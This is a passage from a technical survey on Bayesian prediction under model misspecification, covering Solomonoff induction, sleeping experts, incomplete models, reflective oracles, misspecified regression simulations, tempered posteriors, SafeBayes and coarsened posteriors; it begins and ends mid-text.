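Raising the ratios to a power above 1 favours Bob, because it shrinks the small ones. Bob has a strategy that keeps the number of strings with ratios above 2^−i below i(i+1)2^i on every path. When γ = 2, the strings with ratios between 2^−i and twice that contribute at most 4i(i+1)/2^i, and these contributions add up to 32 over all i. When γ = 1, the corresponding limit is 2i(i+1), which grows with i, so the sum has no finite bound. (A few ratios above 1 need separate treatment.)

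### Will the sun always rise?

Bauwens and Kuznetsov use the problem of predicting the sunrise to show an odd consequence of an infinite sum of errors. If the record contains only sunrises, M's probability that the sun will rise every day from now on tends to 1 as the record grows. If an extra bit comes before each sunrise, then for some choices of these bits, the probability of a sunrise on the next day still tends to 1, but the probability that the sun will always rise, calculated by multiplying the daily forecasts with each extra bit taken as given, is 0 however long the record is.

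Both can be true if, for example, a predictor assigns a probability of 1/i to the sun failing to rise on day i. On day 1,000, the predicted chance of failure is only 0.1%. But the predicted chance that the sun rises every day from then through day one million is 999 in a million, also about 0.1%.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine two people who try to predict the sunrise. One sees only sunrises and random data. The other also has a black box that emits a signal every day, with no claimed connection to the world. The second person may come to expect that the sun will someday fail to rise, but never fears that it will fail the next morning. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also give reasons not to take this too seriously. Every computable distribution gives such signals a total probability of zero, and a predictor that takes the signals as given avoids the problem. However, using such a predictor requires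 knowing in advance which bits to predict, which may not be possible if several overlapping events could count as a catastrophe.

### Copying the learner's own forecast

A different construction makes partial rules learnable with a much better bound. It gives the learner a hypothesis that follows the rule where the rule applies and copies the learner's own forecast everywhere else. Where it copies, the hypothesis has the same log loss as the learner, so those losses cancel in Bayes' rule. The −log W limit therefore applies only to the bits the rule covers. The same kind of cancellation let the learner in the paired-bits example discover the copying when both of its hypotheses made the same mistake about the first bit.

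The idea appears in research on "sleeping experts". Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, study a learner that combines forecasts from specialists, each of which may abstain on any round. In sorting news articles by topic, for instance, a specialist might make a forecast only when a particular word appears. Their Bayesian version has three steps:

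1. Average the forecasts of the specialists that are awake, using their current weights.
2. After the outcome, update those weights by Bayes' rule, keeping their total unchanged.
3. Leave the weights of the sleeping specialists as they were.

Over the rounds when a specialist is awake, the learner's loss exceeds the specialist's by at most −log of the specialist's initial weight. This holds however the data are generated. Suppose one specialist forecasts only the second bit of each pair, gives a 99% probability that it copies the first, and starts with a weight of one in a million. If the copying never fails, the learner loses at most about 165 bits on the second bits of 10,000 pairs, whatever the first bits are. Of these, 145 come from the specialist's own loss and 20 from its low initial weight.

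This algorithm does not mention copying, but Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, explain that it is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian averaging in which every sleeping specialist repeats the learner's forecast. They credit this idea to Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk, whose *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) also allows experts to abstain. The definition looks circular, since the learner's forecast is an average that includes the sleepers' forecasts. But the equation has only one solution. Suppose a specialist with weight 0.2 forecasts 0.9, another with weight 0.3 forecasts 0.5, and the rest are asleep. The learner's forecast f must satisfy

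f = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × f

so f = 0.66, which is the weighted average of the two that are awake. Under log loss, a specialist that makes the same forecast as the learner neither gains nor loses weight, which is why the algorithm leaves the sleepers alone.

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't get this benefit automatically, even though its model is large. A hypothesis that copies M's forecasts has to compute them, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate those forecasts from below, although programs can approximate M itself that way. The divergence result confirms that M's model doesn't contain the copying hypothesis, because if it did, the errors on the selected bits would have a finite sum.

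### Incomplete models

A sleeping specialist either forecasts the whole next observation or abstains. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) allows more general partial knowledge by using incomplete models, which are convex sets of probability distributions. For example, the rule "the second bit repeats the first" corresponds to the set of all distributions that give it probability 1, whatever they imply about the first bits. This set is convex because any mixture of distributions that obey the rule also obeys it.

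An incomplete model can also describe one feature of a single observation. If each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, a model might specify only that the next one is odd. In another of Kosoy's examples, the model specifies only that each of three possible outcomes has a probability of at least 0.1. This model fits any process observed through a sensor that reports a uniformly random outcome 30% of the time.

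Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that the true distribution satisfies. The data source may be adversarial, and the unconstrained observations may even depend on the forecasts. Convergence also holds for predictions about observations a fixed number of steps ahead, which the usual results for sleeping experts don't cover.

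In the proof, the forecaster sets prices for bets on future observations, and a collection of gamblers trade at those prices. Suppose the second bit of every pair repeats the first, but a ticket that pays $1 when this happens always sells for 80 cents. A gambler who bought the ticket for every pair would gain 20 cents each time, so their total winnings would grow without limit. The forecaster chooses its prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, and this limits what any one of them can gain. The price of the ticket must therefore approach $1. A fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. Kosoy's theorem gives no rate of convergence.

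### A predictor that can refer to itself

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) returns to the copying construction and obtains a rate. Solomonoff's predictor could not model its own forecasts. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved to exist in 2015, remove this obstacle. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers whether a randomized program's probability of outputting 1 is above some threshold, even when the program consults the same oracle.

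The oracle avoids contradictions from self-reference by answering at random when the probability it is asked about exactly equals the threshold. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

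The distributions that programs with access to the oracle can produce form a class that contains an optimal predictor for all its members. These programs can look up that predictor's forecasts, so the class also contains hypotheses that copy them. Neither this predictor nor Solomonoff's can run on an actual computer.

Kusum's theorem covers rules that give a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. Where a rule determines the bit, the two limits coincide. Where it has no content, they are 0 and 1. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the permitted interval, K the length of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C a constant that does not depend on the rule. For every data source that obeys the rule,

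2 × E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

If we ignore C, the expected sum of squared distances for a 100-bit rule is at most about 35, so on average at most about 3,500 forecasts miss the interval by more than 0.1.

The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that moves each of the predictor's forecasts to the nearest permitted value, leaving permitted forecasts unchanged. Suppose the rule requires a probability of at least 0.6 and the predictor forecasts 0.5. The hypothesis then forecasts 0.6. Its expected advantage in log loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.020 if the true probability is 0.6, and 0.061 if it is 0.7. In general, the expected advantage is at least 2dₜ², which here is 0.02. Because the hypothesis belongs to the predictor's class, its total advantage cannot exceed (K + C) × ln 2, and the bound follows.

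The argument gives a stronger result when a rule fixes bits completely. The hypothesis has no loss on those bits, so the predictor's total loss on them is at most (K + C) × ln 2, and so is the sum of its error probabilities. The infinite sums that Bauwens and Kuznetsov found for the ordinary predictor cannot occur here, and the bound grows only linearly with the length of the rule.

Kusum uses a similar comparison to show that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, even one with no rule to find. If the predictor kept forecasting 70% for events that happened only 60% of the time, a hypothesis that changed those forecasts to 60% would gain about 0.023 per forecast. After enough forecasts, its total gain would exceed the limit.

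### Rules that give only probabilities

A rule may determine the probability of a bit without determining the bit itself, as when the second bit has a 90% chance of matching the first. Kusum's theorem covers such rules for the reflective predictor. Lattimore and colleagues listed as open in 2011 whether the ordinary normalized predictor learns them, and Kusum wrote in August 2026 that the reflective result does not settle this. The proof Lattimore and colleagues gave in 2011 stops each program at its first violation of the rule, but no single bit can violate a rule that only sets a probability of 90%. They expected that an answer would need a different approach.

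They also left open whether their theorem holds when the procedure that computes the rule may run forever instead of declining to make a prediction. They suspected that it fails, because an observer could no longer tell where a program first breaks the rule.

### From forecasts to decisions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, extends incomplete models from forecasting to choice. Its hypotheses are again convex sets of distributions, and the agent judges each course of action by its lowest expected payoff over the distributions in the set. Suppose an agent knows only that the second bit in each pair repeats the first, and can bet $1 at even odds on any bit. If it bets on a first bit, some distribution in the set makes it certain to lose, so its lowest expected payoff is a loss of $1. If it bets that the second bit will repeat the first, it gains $1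 under every distribution in the set. The agent therefore bets only on second bits, without assigning probabilities to the first ones.

Learning is more complicated than in the Bayesian case, because an agent that simply conditioned every distribution in the set on what it had seen could come to reject a plan it had judged best at the start. The infra-Bayesian update rule prevents this by also tracking what the plan would have earned if the observations had been different.

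## Simulations of Bayesian regression with uneven noise

Grünwald and van Ommen used linear regression with standard priors to look for a failure like the one Grünwald and Langford found. Their model contains the right curve but wrongly assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

### The experiment

The learner predicts an outcome y from a list of inputs. It averages over nested submodels, where submodel p uses only the first p inputs:

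y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ + noise

The noise is normal with an unknown variance σ², the same for every observation. In one version p can be anything from 0 to 50, and in another it can go up to 100. Only the first four inputs affect the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1, so submodel 4 is the smallest that contains the right curve. The prior favours small submodels, with weights proportional to 1/[(p + 2) log²(p + 2)], and centres every coefficient on zero. Its scale for σ² matches the true average, 1/40. (The journal article prints 40, apparently a slip, since the technical report gives 1/40 and explains the choice.)

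In the control condition, the model is correct. The inputs are independent and standard normal, and the noise variance is 1/40. In the other condition, a fair coin flip determines whether each observation is easy or hard. In easy observations, the inputs and the outcome are all exactly zero. Hard observations are generated as in the control condition, but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance over all observations is still 1/40.

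The easy points lie exactly on the right curve, and the best distribution in the model has the correct coefficients and a σ² of 1/40. Half of the observations are identical and carry little information, so a good method should need about twice as many observations as in the control.

### What the learner did

In the control, the learner found the right submodel, predicted accurately and correctly estimated the size of its errors, whether it had 50 inputs or 100. These results are averages over 30 runs.

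With uneven noise and 50 inputs, the learner's squared error was about three times the lowest achievable value (0.025) for about the first 100 observations. Ignoring the inputs and always predicting zero would have given a squared error of only 0.045. The submodel with the highest posterior probability had far more than four inputs at first, and the learner settled on the right one only after about 150 observations. It was also overconfident, because its actual squared error was larger than its forecasts implied.

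Allowing 100 inputs made no difference in the control but considerably delayed the recovery when the noise was uneven. The extra inputs are unrelated to the outcome in both conditions, so they do harm only when combined with the wrong noise assumption.

### Why points on the right curve do damage

Outliers are a familiar problem in regression, but these data have none. The trouble comes from points that fit too well.

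At an easy point every input is zero, so the slopes have no effect and each curve predicts its intercept, b₀. The many observations at zero determine the intercept precisely. Hypotheses with very different slopes therefore make similar predictions at zero and different ones elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. The real noise has the same pattern, but no single hypothesis in the model does.

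The forecast can be narrow at zero only if the hypotheses also have a small σ². Large submodels can have a small σ² because they fit the noise. While there are fewer than about 50 hard points, a curve with 50 inputs can pass close to nearly all of them, which makes the noise look tiny. This probably explains why the problem lessens at around 100 observations, about half of which are hard.

To illustrate the scoring with invented but plausible numbers, suppose the averaged forecast is roughly normal, with a variance of 0.0025 at zero and 0.1 elsewhere. Its squared error is 0 on easy points and 0.15 on hard ones, or three times the optimum overall. The log losses in the table use natural logarithms and can be negative because the outcome is continuous, so its probability density can exceed 1.

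| Average log loss | Easy points | Hard points | All points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single distribution (right curve, variance 0.025) | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 |
| Averaged forecast | −2.08 | 0.52 | −0.78 |
| Single hypothesis, right curve, variance 0.0025 | −2.08 | 7.92 | 2.92 |

The averaged forecast gains 1.15 on each easy point and loses 0.44 on each hard one. A single hypothesis with the same small variance gains as much on the easy points at zero but predicts the hard points very badly, even with the right curve. Bayes' rule scores each submodel by the total log loss of its averaged forecasts, so a large submodel gains weight by predicting well at zero even though its curves are badly wrong elsewhere. In Grünwald and Langford's problem, the bad classifiers likewise agreed on easy examples and disagreed on hard ones.

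Two further results from a version with polynomial curves support this explanation. After 50 observations, the variance of the averaged forecast at zero was far below that of the best distribution. The learner also performed very well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it only on the hard points, so discarding about half the data improved its predictions even though all the discarded points lay exactly on the right curve.

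Other simulations fixed σ² in advance, which stops the forecast's variance from falling below the chosen value. Averaging over submodels worked well when σ² was set to three times its best value, but the problem returned when σ² was set to a third of its best value.

### Hypercompression as a warning sign

In the run examined in detail, the learner's total log loss was lower than that of the best single distribution until about 100 observations. After about 90, it was lower by more than 30 nats. A lead of 0.35 per observation, as in the table, would be enough to produce this gap.

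Such a lead is almost impossible under the learner's own beliefs, which give a lead of K bits a chance of at most 2^−K. With natural logarithms the limit is e^−K, or about 1 in 10 trillion for K = 30. The limit does not depend on what is wrong with the model, and an analyst can state the test before seeing any data.

A practical difficulty is that the experimenters knew the best distribution and an analyst does not. The hypothesis that fits best in hindsight is no substitute. An average of probabilities can't exceed the largest of them, so the learner's forecasts never beat that hypothesis, however wrong the model is. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore also consider a quantity that requires only the posterior, which they call the mixability gap. For each observation it is

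(average log loss of the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior) − (log loss of their averaged forecast)

The gap is never negative, and it is close to zero when the hypotheses with substantial weight make nearly the same forecast. For countable models whose probability ratios have a fixed limit, it has been proved that a learner should expect the total gap to grow only about as fast as a power of log n.

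When the learner gives equal weight to the two coins that land heads 20% and 80% of the time, the gap on the next toss is 0.32 bits. If one of them is the real coin, the learner soon identifies it, and the total gap averages about 1 bit however long the tossing continues. If the real coin is fair, the weights keep returning to equality, and the total gap averages about 80 bits after 10,000 tosses. The posterior still looks decisive at most moments, so an analyst who inspected it only once would probably miss the problem.

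In the regression run, hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior predicted very badly until about 100 observations, while their average had a low log loss. The gap between the two losses was large while the learner was going wrong. The theorem's conditions do not cover regression, so it sets no exact threshold for alarm there. A small gap also does not show that a model is right. The help desk's Poisson posterior concentrates on a single distribution, which makes the gap small, but that distribution is still wrong about quiet hours.

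### Ridge regression and empirical Bayes

In a second experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen removed the choice between submodels. Ridge regression always uses every input but shrinks the coefficients towards zero. It picks the coefficients that minimize

(sum of squared errors on the data) + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

where a larger λ means more shrinkage. A Bayesian learner with a normal prior arrives at the same estimate, with λ determined by the width of the prior. With 50 inputs and λ = 1, the learner again had large errors, was overconfident and recovered slowly. With 100 inputs the bad period lasted much longer.

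For squared error, this is weaker evidence against the noise assumption than it seems. An easy point has zero inputs and a zero outcome, so its squared error doesn't depend on the slopes. It only helps hold the intercept at its true value of zero, so the estimated slopes are almost the same as they would be without the easy points.

The hard points have twice the control's noise variance, but only half of new observations are hard. The squared error after 2n observations should then be close to the control's after n, which is no worse than we would expect from losing half the data. Grünwald and van Ommen report that ordinary Bayes also performed poorly in the ridge control, because the true coefficients were much smaller than expected under the prior. But the easy points make the learner underestimate σ², so they can still explain its overconfidence.

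Empirical Bayes chooses λ from the data by finding the value that gives the observed outcomes the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest total log loss when the learner predicts them one at a time. It was the best method by every measure in the control, but it did very badly with uneven noise because it chose far too little shrinkage. The reason is again the low log loss at zero, which favours values of λ that let the curves follow the noise. Putting a prior on λ and averaging over it gave essentially the same result, because this extra layer of Bayesian learning used the same misleading score.

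Grünwald and van Ommen also tried methods that choose a submodel without using a posterior over submodels. These were the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalize extra parameters, and several forms of cross-validation, which tests each submodel on data left out of the fit. With all of these methods, the error rose at first. The Bayesian criterion and tenfold cross-validation eventually selected the right submodel, but leave-one-out cross-validation often continued to select one that was too large.

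### How far the result extends

A theorem by De Blasi and Walker implies that the learner eventually recovers if the number of inputs has any finite limit, but the theorem's conditions are not met without one. Recovery came later with 100 inputs than with 50, so Grünwald and van Ommen expect that a learner with unlimited inputs would never recover, though the experiments do not prove this.

They also describe their data source as "evilly chosen". The table gives the results for averaging over submodels. The technical report includes tests of many variations.

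| Change to the experiment | Effect on ordinary Bayes |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the points are easy, not half | Smaller errors and faster recovery |
| Easy points vary, with inputs and noise a fifth of the usual size | Same problems on a smaller scale |
| Easy points all move to another place on the right curve | No noticeable change |
| True intercept and easy outcomes are 0.5, not 0 | Smaller errors, but recovery still takes about 150 observations |
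| True coefficients are 1, not 0.1 | Recovery shortly after 50 observations |
| Equal prior weight on every submodel | No noticeable change |
| Less informative prior recommended by Raftery and colleagues | Good results with half the points easy; errors about 20 times larger with three quarters easy |

The third row fits the explanation above because repeated observations at any place force the curves to agree there. The last row shows that changing the prior can hide the problem without removing it.

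Half of the observations are identical, and Grünwald and van Ommen concede that this misspecification "would presumably be easily spotted in practice". The variation with noisy easy points is more realistic, but the effect there is weaker. Rianne de Heide's 2016 master's thesis gives some preliminary evidence that the problem also occurs in real data. Ordinary Bayes overfitted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution measurements from London, both of which appear to have uneven noise.

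Independent reruns of the simulations are hard to find. A poster by de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, shows the same overfitting with curves built from sine and cosine waves, but two of its three authors ran the original study. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) includes one of the original curves as an example of error that rises with more data. According to the survey, the rise is not due to outliers or to "peaking", an increase in error when the number of observations is close to the number of coefficients. The control supports this view for averaging over submodels, because the learner did well there with the same inputs, but peaking may explain much of the squared error for ridge regression with a fixed λ.

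*On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) might seem to conflict with these results. It concludes that, within a broad class of density estimation models, a posterior can fail to converge only if the prior encodes implausibly precise knowledge of the true distribution. The regression experiments used standard priors, and the same priors worked well when the noise assumption was correct.

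## Giving the data less weight: tempered posteriors and SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for the overfitting in their regression simulations was to weaken the influence of the data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior of h ∝ (prior of h) × (likelihood of h)^η

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the learner keeps its prior whatever the data. The log posterior odds on two hypotheses are the log prior odds plus η times the difference in their total log loss, so with η = 1/2 each observation counts half as much as it does in ordinary Bayes.

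### Why a smaller exponent can restore convergence

Grünwald and Langford's classification problem shows the effect of tempering. After 1,000 examples, the good classifier had a log loss of about 722 bits. A lucky bad classifier had no log loss, but its low prior weight added a penalty of about 600 bits. Tempering with η = 1/2 halves the log loss and leaves the prior penalty unchanged. The good classifier's total falls to about 361 bits while the lucky one's stays at about 600, so the good classifier has more posterior weight.

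The good classifier also has to beat all its rivals together. For one observation, let r be the probability that a rival gave to it, divided by the probability that the best hypothesis gave to it. Each observation multiplies the rival's weight, relative to the best hypothesis, by r^η. After n independent observations, the expected value of the combined factor is

(E[r^η])^n

If E[r^η] is below 1 by some fixed margin for every rival, the rivals' expected total weight shrinks exponentially. The number of rivals doesn't matter, because their prior weights add up to at most 1. In the classification problem, E[r^η] is 1.25 for a bad classifier with θ = 0 when η = 1, which lets the bad classifiers gain weight as a group. When η = 0.4, it falls to 0.85, and no value of θ raises it above 0.99.

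Grünwald and van Ommen show that a tempered posterior with a small enough η is also an ordinary posterior, but for a different model. Let g be the true distribution and f_θ* the closest one in the original model. The new model replaces each f_θ by

g(x) × [f_θ(x) ÷ f_θ*(x)]^η

The probabilities in each new distribution add up to E[r^η], so they are valid if this sum is at most 1. If it is less than 1, the missing probability can go to an extra outcome that never occurs. At θ = θ*, the bracket equals 1 and the new distribution is the true one. When the learner applies Bayes' rule to this model, g(x) and f_θ*(x) appear in the weight of every hypothesis and cancel, leaving the prior times f_θ(x)^η, so the learner doesn't need to know either of them.

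Since the new model contains the truth, no mixture of its members can be closer to the truth than its best member, and the convergence theorems for correct models apply. However, learning is slower. The error bound is of order (log n)/(ηn), so η = 1/4 may require about four times as much data as η = 1. Mildner's convergence rates for dependent observations also cover tempered posteriors.

How small η must be depends on the error in the model. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, show that for normal data with a fixed assumed variance, the condition E[r^η] ≤ 1 holds exactly when

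η ≤ (assumed variance) ÷ (true variance)

For the Poisson and similar one-parameter families, this ratio is an upper limit on η. At the help desk, where the Poisson variance is 9 and the true variance is 36, the limit is 1/4. Keeping η within this limit is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, since the help desk's learner finds the correct mean even with η = 1. If a model overstates the noise, η can be above 1.

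De Heide and colleagues also prove that some positive η satisfies the condition in a broad class of regressions, including logistic regression. Their proof requires that the model contain the correct regression curve, that the parameters and inputs stay within bounds, and that extreme outcomes be exponentially rare. They expect that such an η often exists even when the model does not contain the correct curve, but they have not proved it.

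Tempering cannot help a learner settle on one of two hypotheses that are equally close to the truth. For example, if a coin is fair and the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 20% and 80%, E[r^η] exceeds 1 for every positive η. A small η makes the learner's swings between the two hypotheses smaller but doesn't end them.

### How SafeBayes chooses η

The right η depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, does this in four steps:

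1. Choose a grid of candidate values. In the regression simulations these were 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), or 25 values in all.
2. For each η, go through the data in order, and before each observation compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Record the log loss that a hypothesis drawn at random from this posterior would have, on average, on the next observation.
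4. Add up these losses and choose the η with the smallest total, taking the larger value if there is a tie.

The third step differs from ordinary Bayesian practice, which would score the averaged forecast. In the numerical example of the regression problem, the best single distribution had an average log loss of −0.43, and the averaged forecast had −0.78. Scoring the averaged forecast therefore favours η near 1, where hypercompression is strongest. But a hypothesis drawn from the posterior that produces this forecast has a very high loss. A tempered posterior concentrated near the best distribution would score about −0.43 whether the loss is measured on its averaged forecast or on hypotheses drawn from it, so SafeBayes ranks it higher.

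A second version of SafeBayes scores the single hypothesis whose parameters are the posterior averages. This hypothesis also belongs to the model, so mixing hypotheses cannot improve its score.

Ridge regression directly tests this explanation, because tempering with exponent η gives the same estimated coefficients as ordinary Bayes with a shrinkage parameter of λ = 1/η. Empirical Bayes chooses λ by the loss of the averaged forecast, and in the simulations with uneven noise it chose far too little shrinkage. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing η by leave-one-out cross-validation. This did very badly with log loss, while squared error gave accurate predictions but could not be used to detect whether the learner was overconfident.

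### Results on simulated and real data

In the main regression simulations with uneven noise, both versions of SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach a given error, which is what a good method should need. Doubling the number of available inputs to 100 made hardly any difference. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

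In an example with polynomial curves and 100 observations, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4, which is close to the value the theory suggests. For rivals that pass through the easy points and have the same σ² as the best distribution, the condition on r holds up to η = 1/2, because the noise at the hard points has twice the variance the model assumes. Rivals with a smaller σ² require a somewhat lower η.

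In ridge regression, the version with random draws still had an error that rose for a while as data arrived, though much less than with ordinary Bayes. The version with averaged parameters had a steadily falling error but was underconfident.

SafeBayes beat ordinary Bayes in the ridge control, where the model was correct. The true coefficients had a variance about 1,000 times smaller than the prior implied, so the extra shrinkage from a lower η helped. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the coefficients from the prior instead, ordinary Bayes did at least as well, and SafeBayes usually selected an η of 1/2 or 1/4 with little loss in performance. An improvement from tempering is therefore not in itself evidence of misspecification, since it can come from a poor prior.

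De Heide and colleagues tested the Bayesian lasso, whose prior gives more weight to coefficients near zero. The true outcome was noise around zero, half the data points lay exactly at the origin, and the learner fitted sums of sine and cosine waves. Ordinary Bayes overfitted, as did the horseshoe, another prior designed for models with few important coefficients. Tempering with η = 0.25 gave an excellent fitted curve, and the variance of the averaged forecast was nearly the same at every input, as it is under each single hypothesis. In a similar logistic regression, tempering with η = 0.125 clearly beat ordinary Bayes.

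The gains on real data were much smaller. De Heide and colleagues used the same Seattle temperature and London air pollution data as de Heide's thesis.

| Mean squared prediction error | Bayesian lasso | Horseshoe | Lasso with SafeBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle temperatures | 6.16 | 6.53 | 6.04 |
| London nitrogen dioxide | 1,201 | 1,169 | 1,142 |

They call the improvement substantial, but it is only about 2% for Seattle and 5% for London compared with the ordinary lasso. Uneven noise may explain the improvement, but extra shrinkage might also have helped for other reasons.

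In another of their simulations, the best η was above 1 even though the model was correct. The true coefficient in a logistic regression was 4, the prior was centred on zero, and η = 3 gave better predictions than η = 1 because it reduced the prior's influence. SafeBayes as described here does not try values of η above 1. It is also slow, because a grid of 25 values of η with 1,000 observations requires computing 25,000 posteriors.

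### Other ways to set the learning rate

In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) compare SafeBayes with three methods that have different aims.

Holmes and Walker (2017) measure how much information one observation adds to the prior. They choose η so that the expected gain from real data equals the gain ordinary Bayes would expect if the closest distribution in the model were true. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) match the large-sample posterior to the distribution of estimates from a bootstrap that repeatedly reweights the data at random. For a single parameter, this gives η = H/V, where H and V are the curvature and slope variance from the sandwich formula. To get the right coverage, Syring and Martin (2019) resample the data many times and adjust η until about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals contain the original estimate.

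The help desk example shows how much these aims differ. The table gives approximate results for a large sample, with a nearly flat prior for SafeBayes.

| Method | η | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 1 | 67% |
| Holmes and Walker | 1/2 or more | At most 83% |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 1/4 | 95% |
| Syring and Martin | 1/4 | 95% |

SafeBayes leaves η at 1 because the posterior is already centred on the best available estimate. Lowering η would only spread the posterior over worse hypotheses and raise the average loss of a hypothesis drawn from it. SafeBayes can therefore keep a learner from drifting away from the pseudo-true parameter and still leave it with intervals that don't achieve their stated coverage.

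In Wu and Martin's simulations of linear and binary regression, Syring and Martin's method achieved the intended coverage most consistently. All the methods did well in some examples, and in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. A single η may also suit some parameters better than others. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports simulations with a misspecified model of interacting counts, in which raising η above its calibrated value generally harmed coverage most for the interaction parameter.

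### A check that cannot see the learning rate

In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) instead proposed choosing the smallest η at which the model passes a check against simulated data. The analyst draws parameters from the tempered posterior, simulates a new data set from them, and compares its log likelihood with that of the real data. The model fails if the real data fit unusually badly compared with the simulated data. They reported promising results with a complex model of how word meanings change.

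Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this check cannot work in ordinary linear regression with normal noise and standard uninformative priors. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result for every η. This is because the fit of the real data depends on their distance from the least-squares curve, which tempering does not move, and the fit of the simulated data depends only on the simulated noise.

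If the variance is unknown, the result does depend on η but not on the data. The learner estimates the noise from the size of the real residuals, so that size cancels in the comparison. The chosen η then depends only on the number of observations, the number of coefficients, the grid and the pass mark, and it is usually the smallest value on the grid. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, this value was 0.1, and the 90% prediction intervals contained 97–99% of new outcomes. They were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as intervals from ordinary Bayes or from an η chosen on held-out data. Le's result does not cover strongly informative priors or other kinds of model, such as the one Zafar and Nicholls used.

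### How the chosen η changes with more data

Many theorems about tempering treat η as a constant, but analysts usually choose it from the data. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, studied how the chosen value changes as the sample grows. They simulated a regression with three inputs and fitted a model that omitted one. Over samples of 100 to 5,000 observations, the values of η chosen by SafeBayes seemed to approach a constant. Those chosen by Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the averaged forecast by log loss on each left-out observation, fell roughly in proportion to 1/n.

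The likely reason is that the omitted input acts as extra noise with variance 1, while the model fixes the noise variance too low. A wide posterior makes up for the missing noise by spreading out the averaged forecast. To keep the posterior wide as data accumulate, η has to fall like 1/n. Choosing η by scoring the averaged forecast can therefore give a value far from 1, because it favors whichever η makes that forecast good, even if the posterior is a poor guide to the parameters.

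We can think of ηn as an effective sample size. If η falls like 1/n, the learner acts as if it had a fixed number of observations, so the prior's influence never fades. Ray and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the tempered posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate if η falls more slowly than 1/n, and they give counterexamples for η falling like 1/n.

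The posterior mean is as accurate as the maximum likelihood estimate only if η falls more slowly than 1/√n. The prior shifts the mean by an amount of order 1/(ηn), and this shift must be small compared with the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n. With 10,000 observations and η = 0.001, the shift is of order 0.1 and the sampling error is of order 0.01.

Ray and colleagues also took samples from wage records for 28,155 American men. SafeBayes nearly always chose an η close to 1, even when they left ethnicity or the square of work experience out of the model.

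### Coarsened posteriors

A learner can also limit its effective sample size on purpose. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that do follow the model. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the ideal data being close to the observed data, instead of equal to them. If closeness means a small KL divergence and the permitted distance has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

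η = α ÷ (α + n)

The effective sample size ηn is close to n when the sample is small and never exceeds α.

In Miller and Dunson's example, experimenters ask whether a success rate is exactly 1/2 and give this hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2. They want to tolerate errors of about 0.02, which corresponds to α = 1,250. Suppose the true rate is 1/2 but corruption shifts the observed rate to 0.51. After 100,000 trials, ordinary Bayes gives the true hypothesis a probability of about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior gives it about 96%. If the observed rate were 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability would be 0.4%.

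Coarsening can also stop clusters from multiplying. In the earlier example, an extra component improved the fit by 0.001 bits per observation. With an effective sample size of at most 1,250, the total gain is at most 1.25 bits, fewer than it takes to describe the component, so the learner leaves it out. When Miller and Dunson simulated two skewed clusters, the number of components kept growing with the sample under the ordinary posterior but settled at two under the coarsened one. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) applies the method to measurements of individual cells, where samples are very large and clusters rarely have exactly the assumed shape.

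The analyst has to choose the tolerance, and the posterior never concentrates fully. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate, because corruption leaves some uncertainty that more data cannot remove. But if the corruption is smaller than expected, the learner discards useful information.

### When tempering stops affecting predictions

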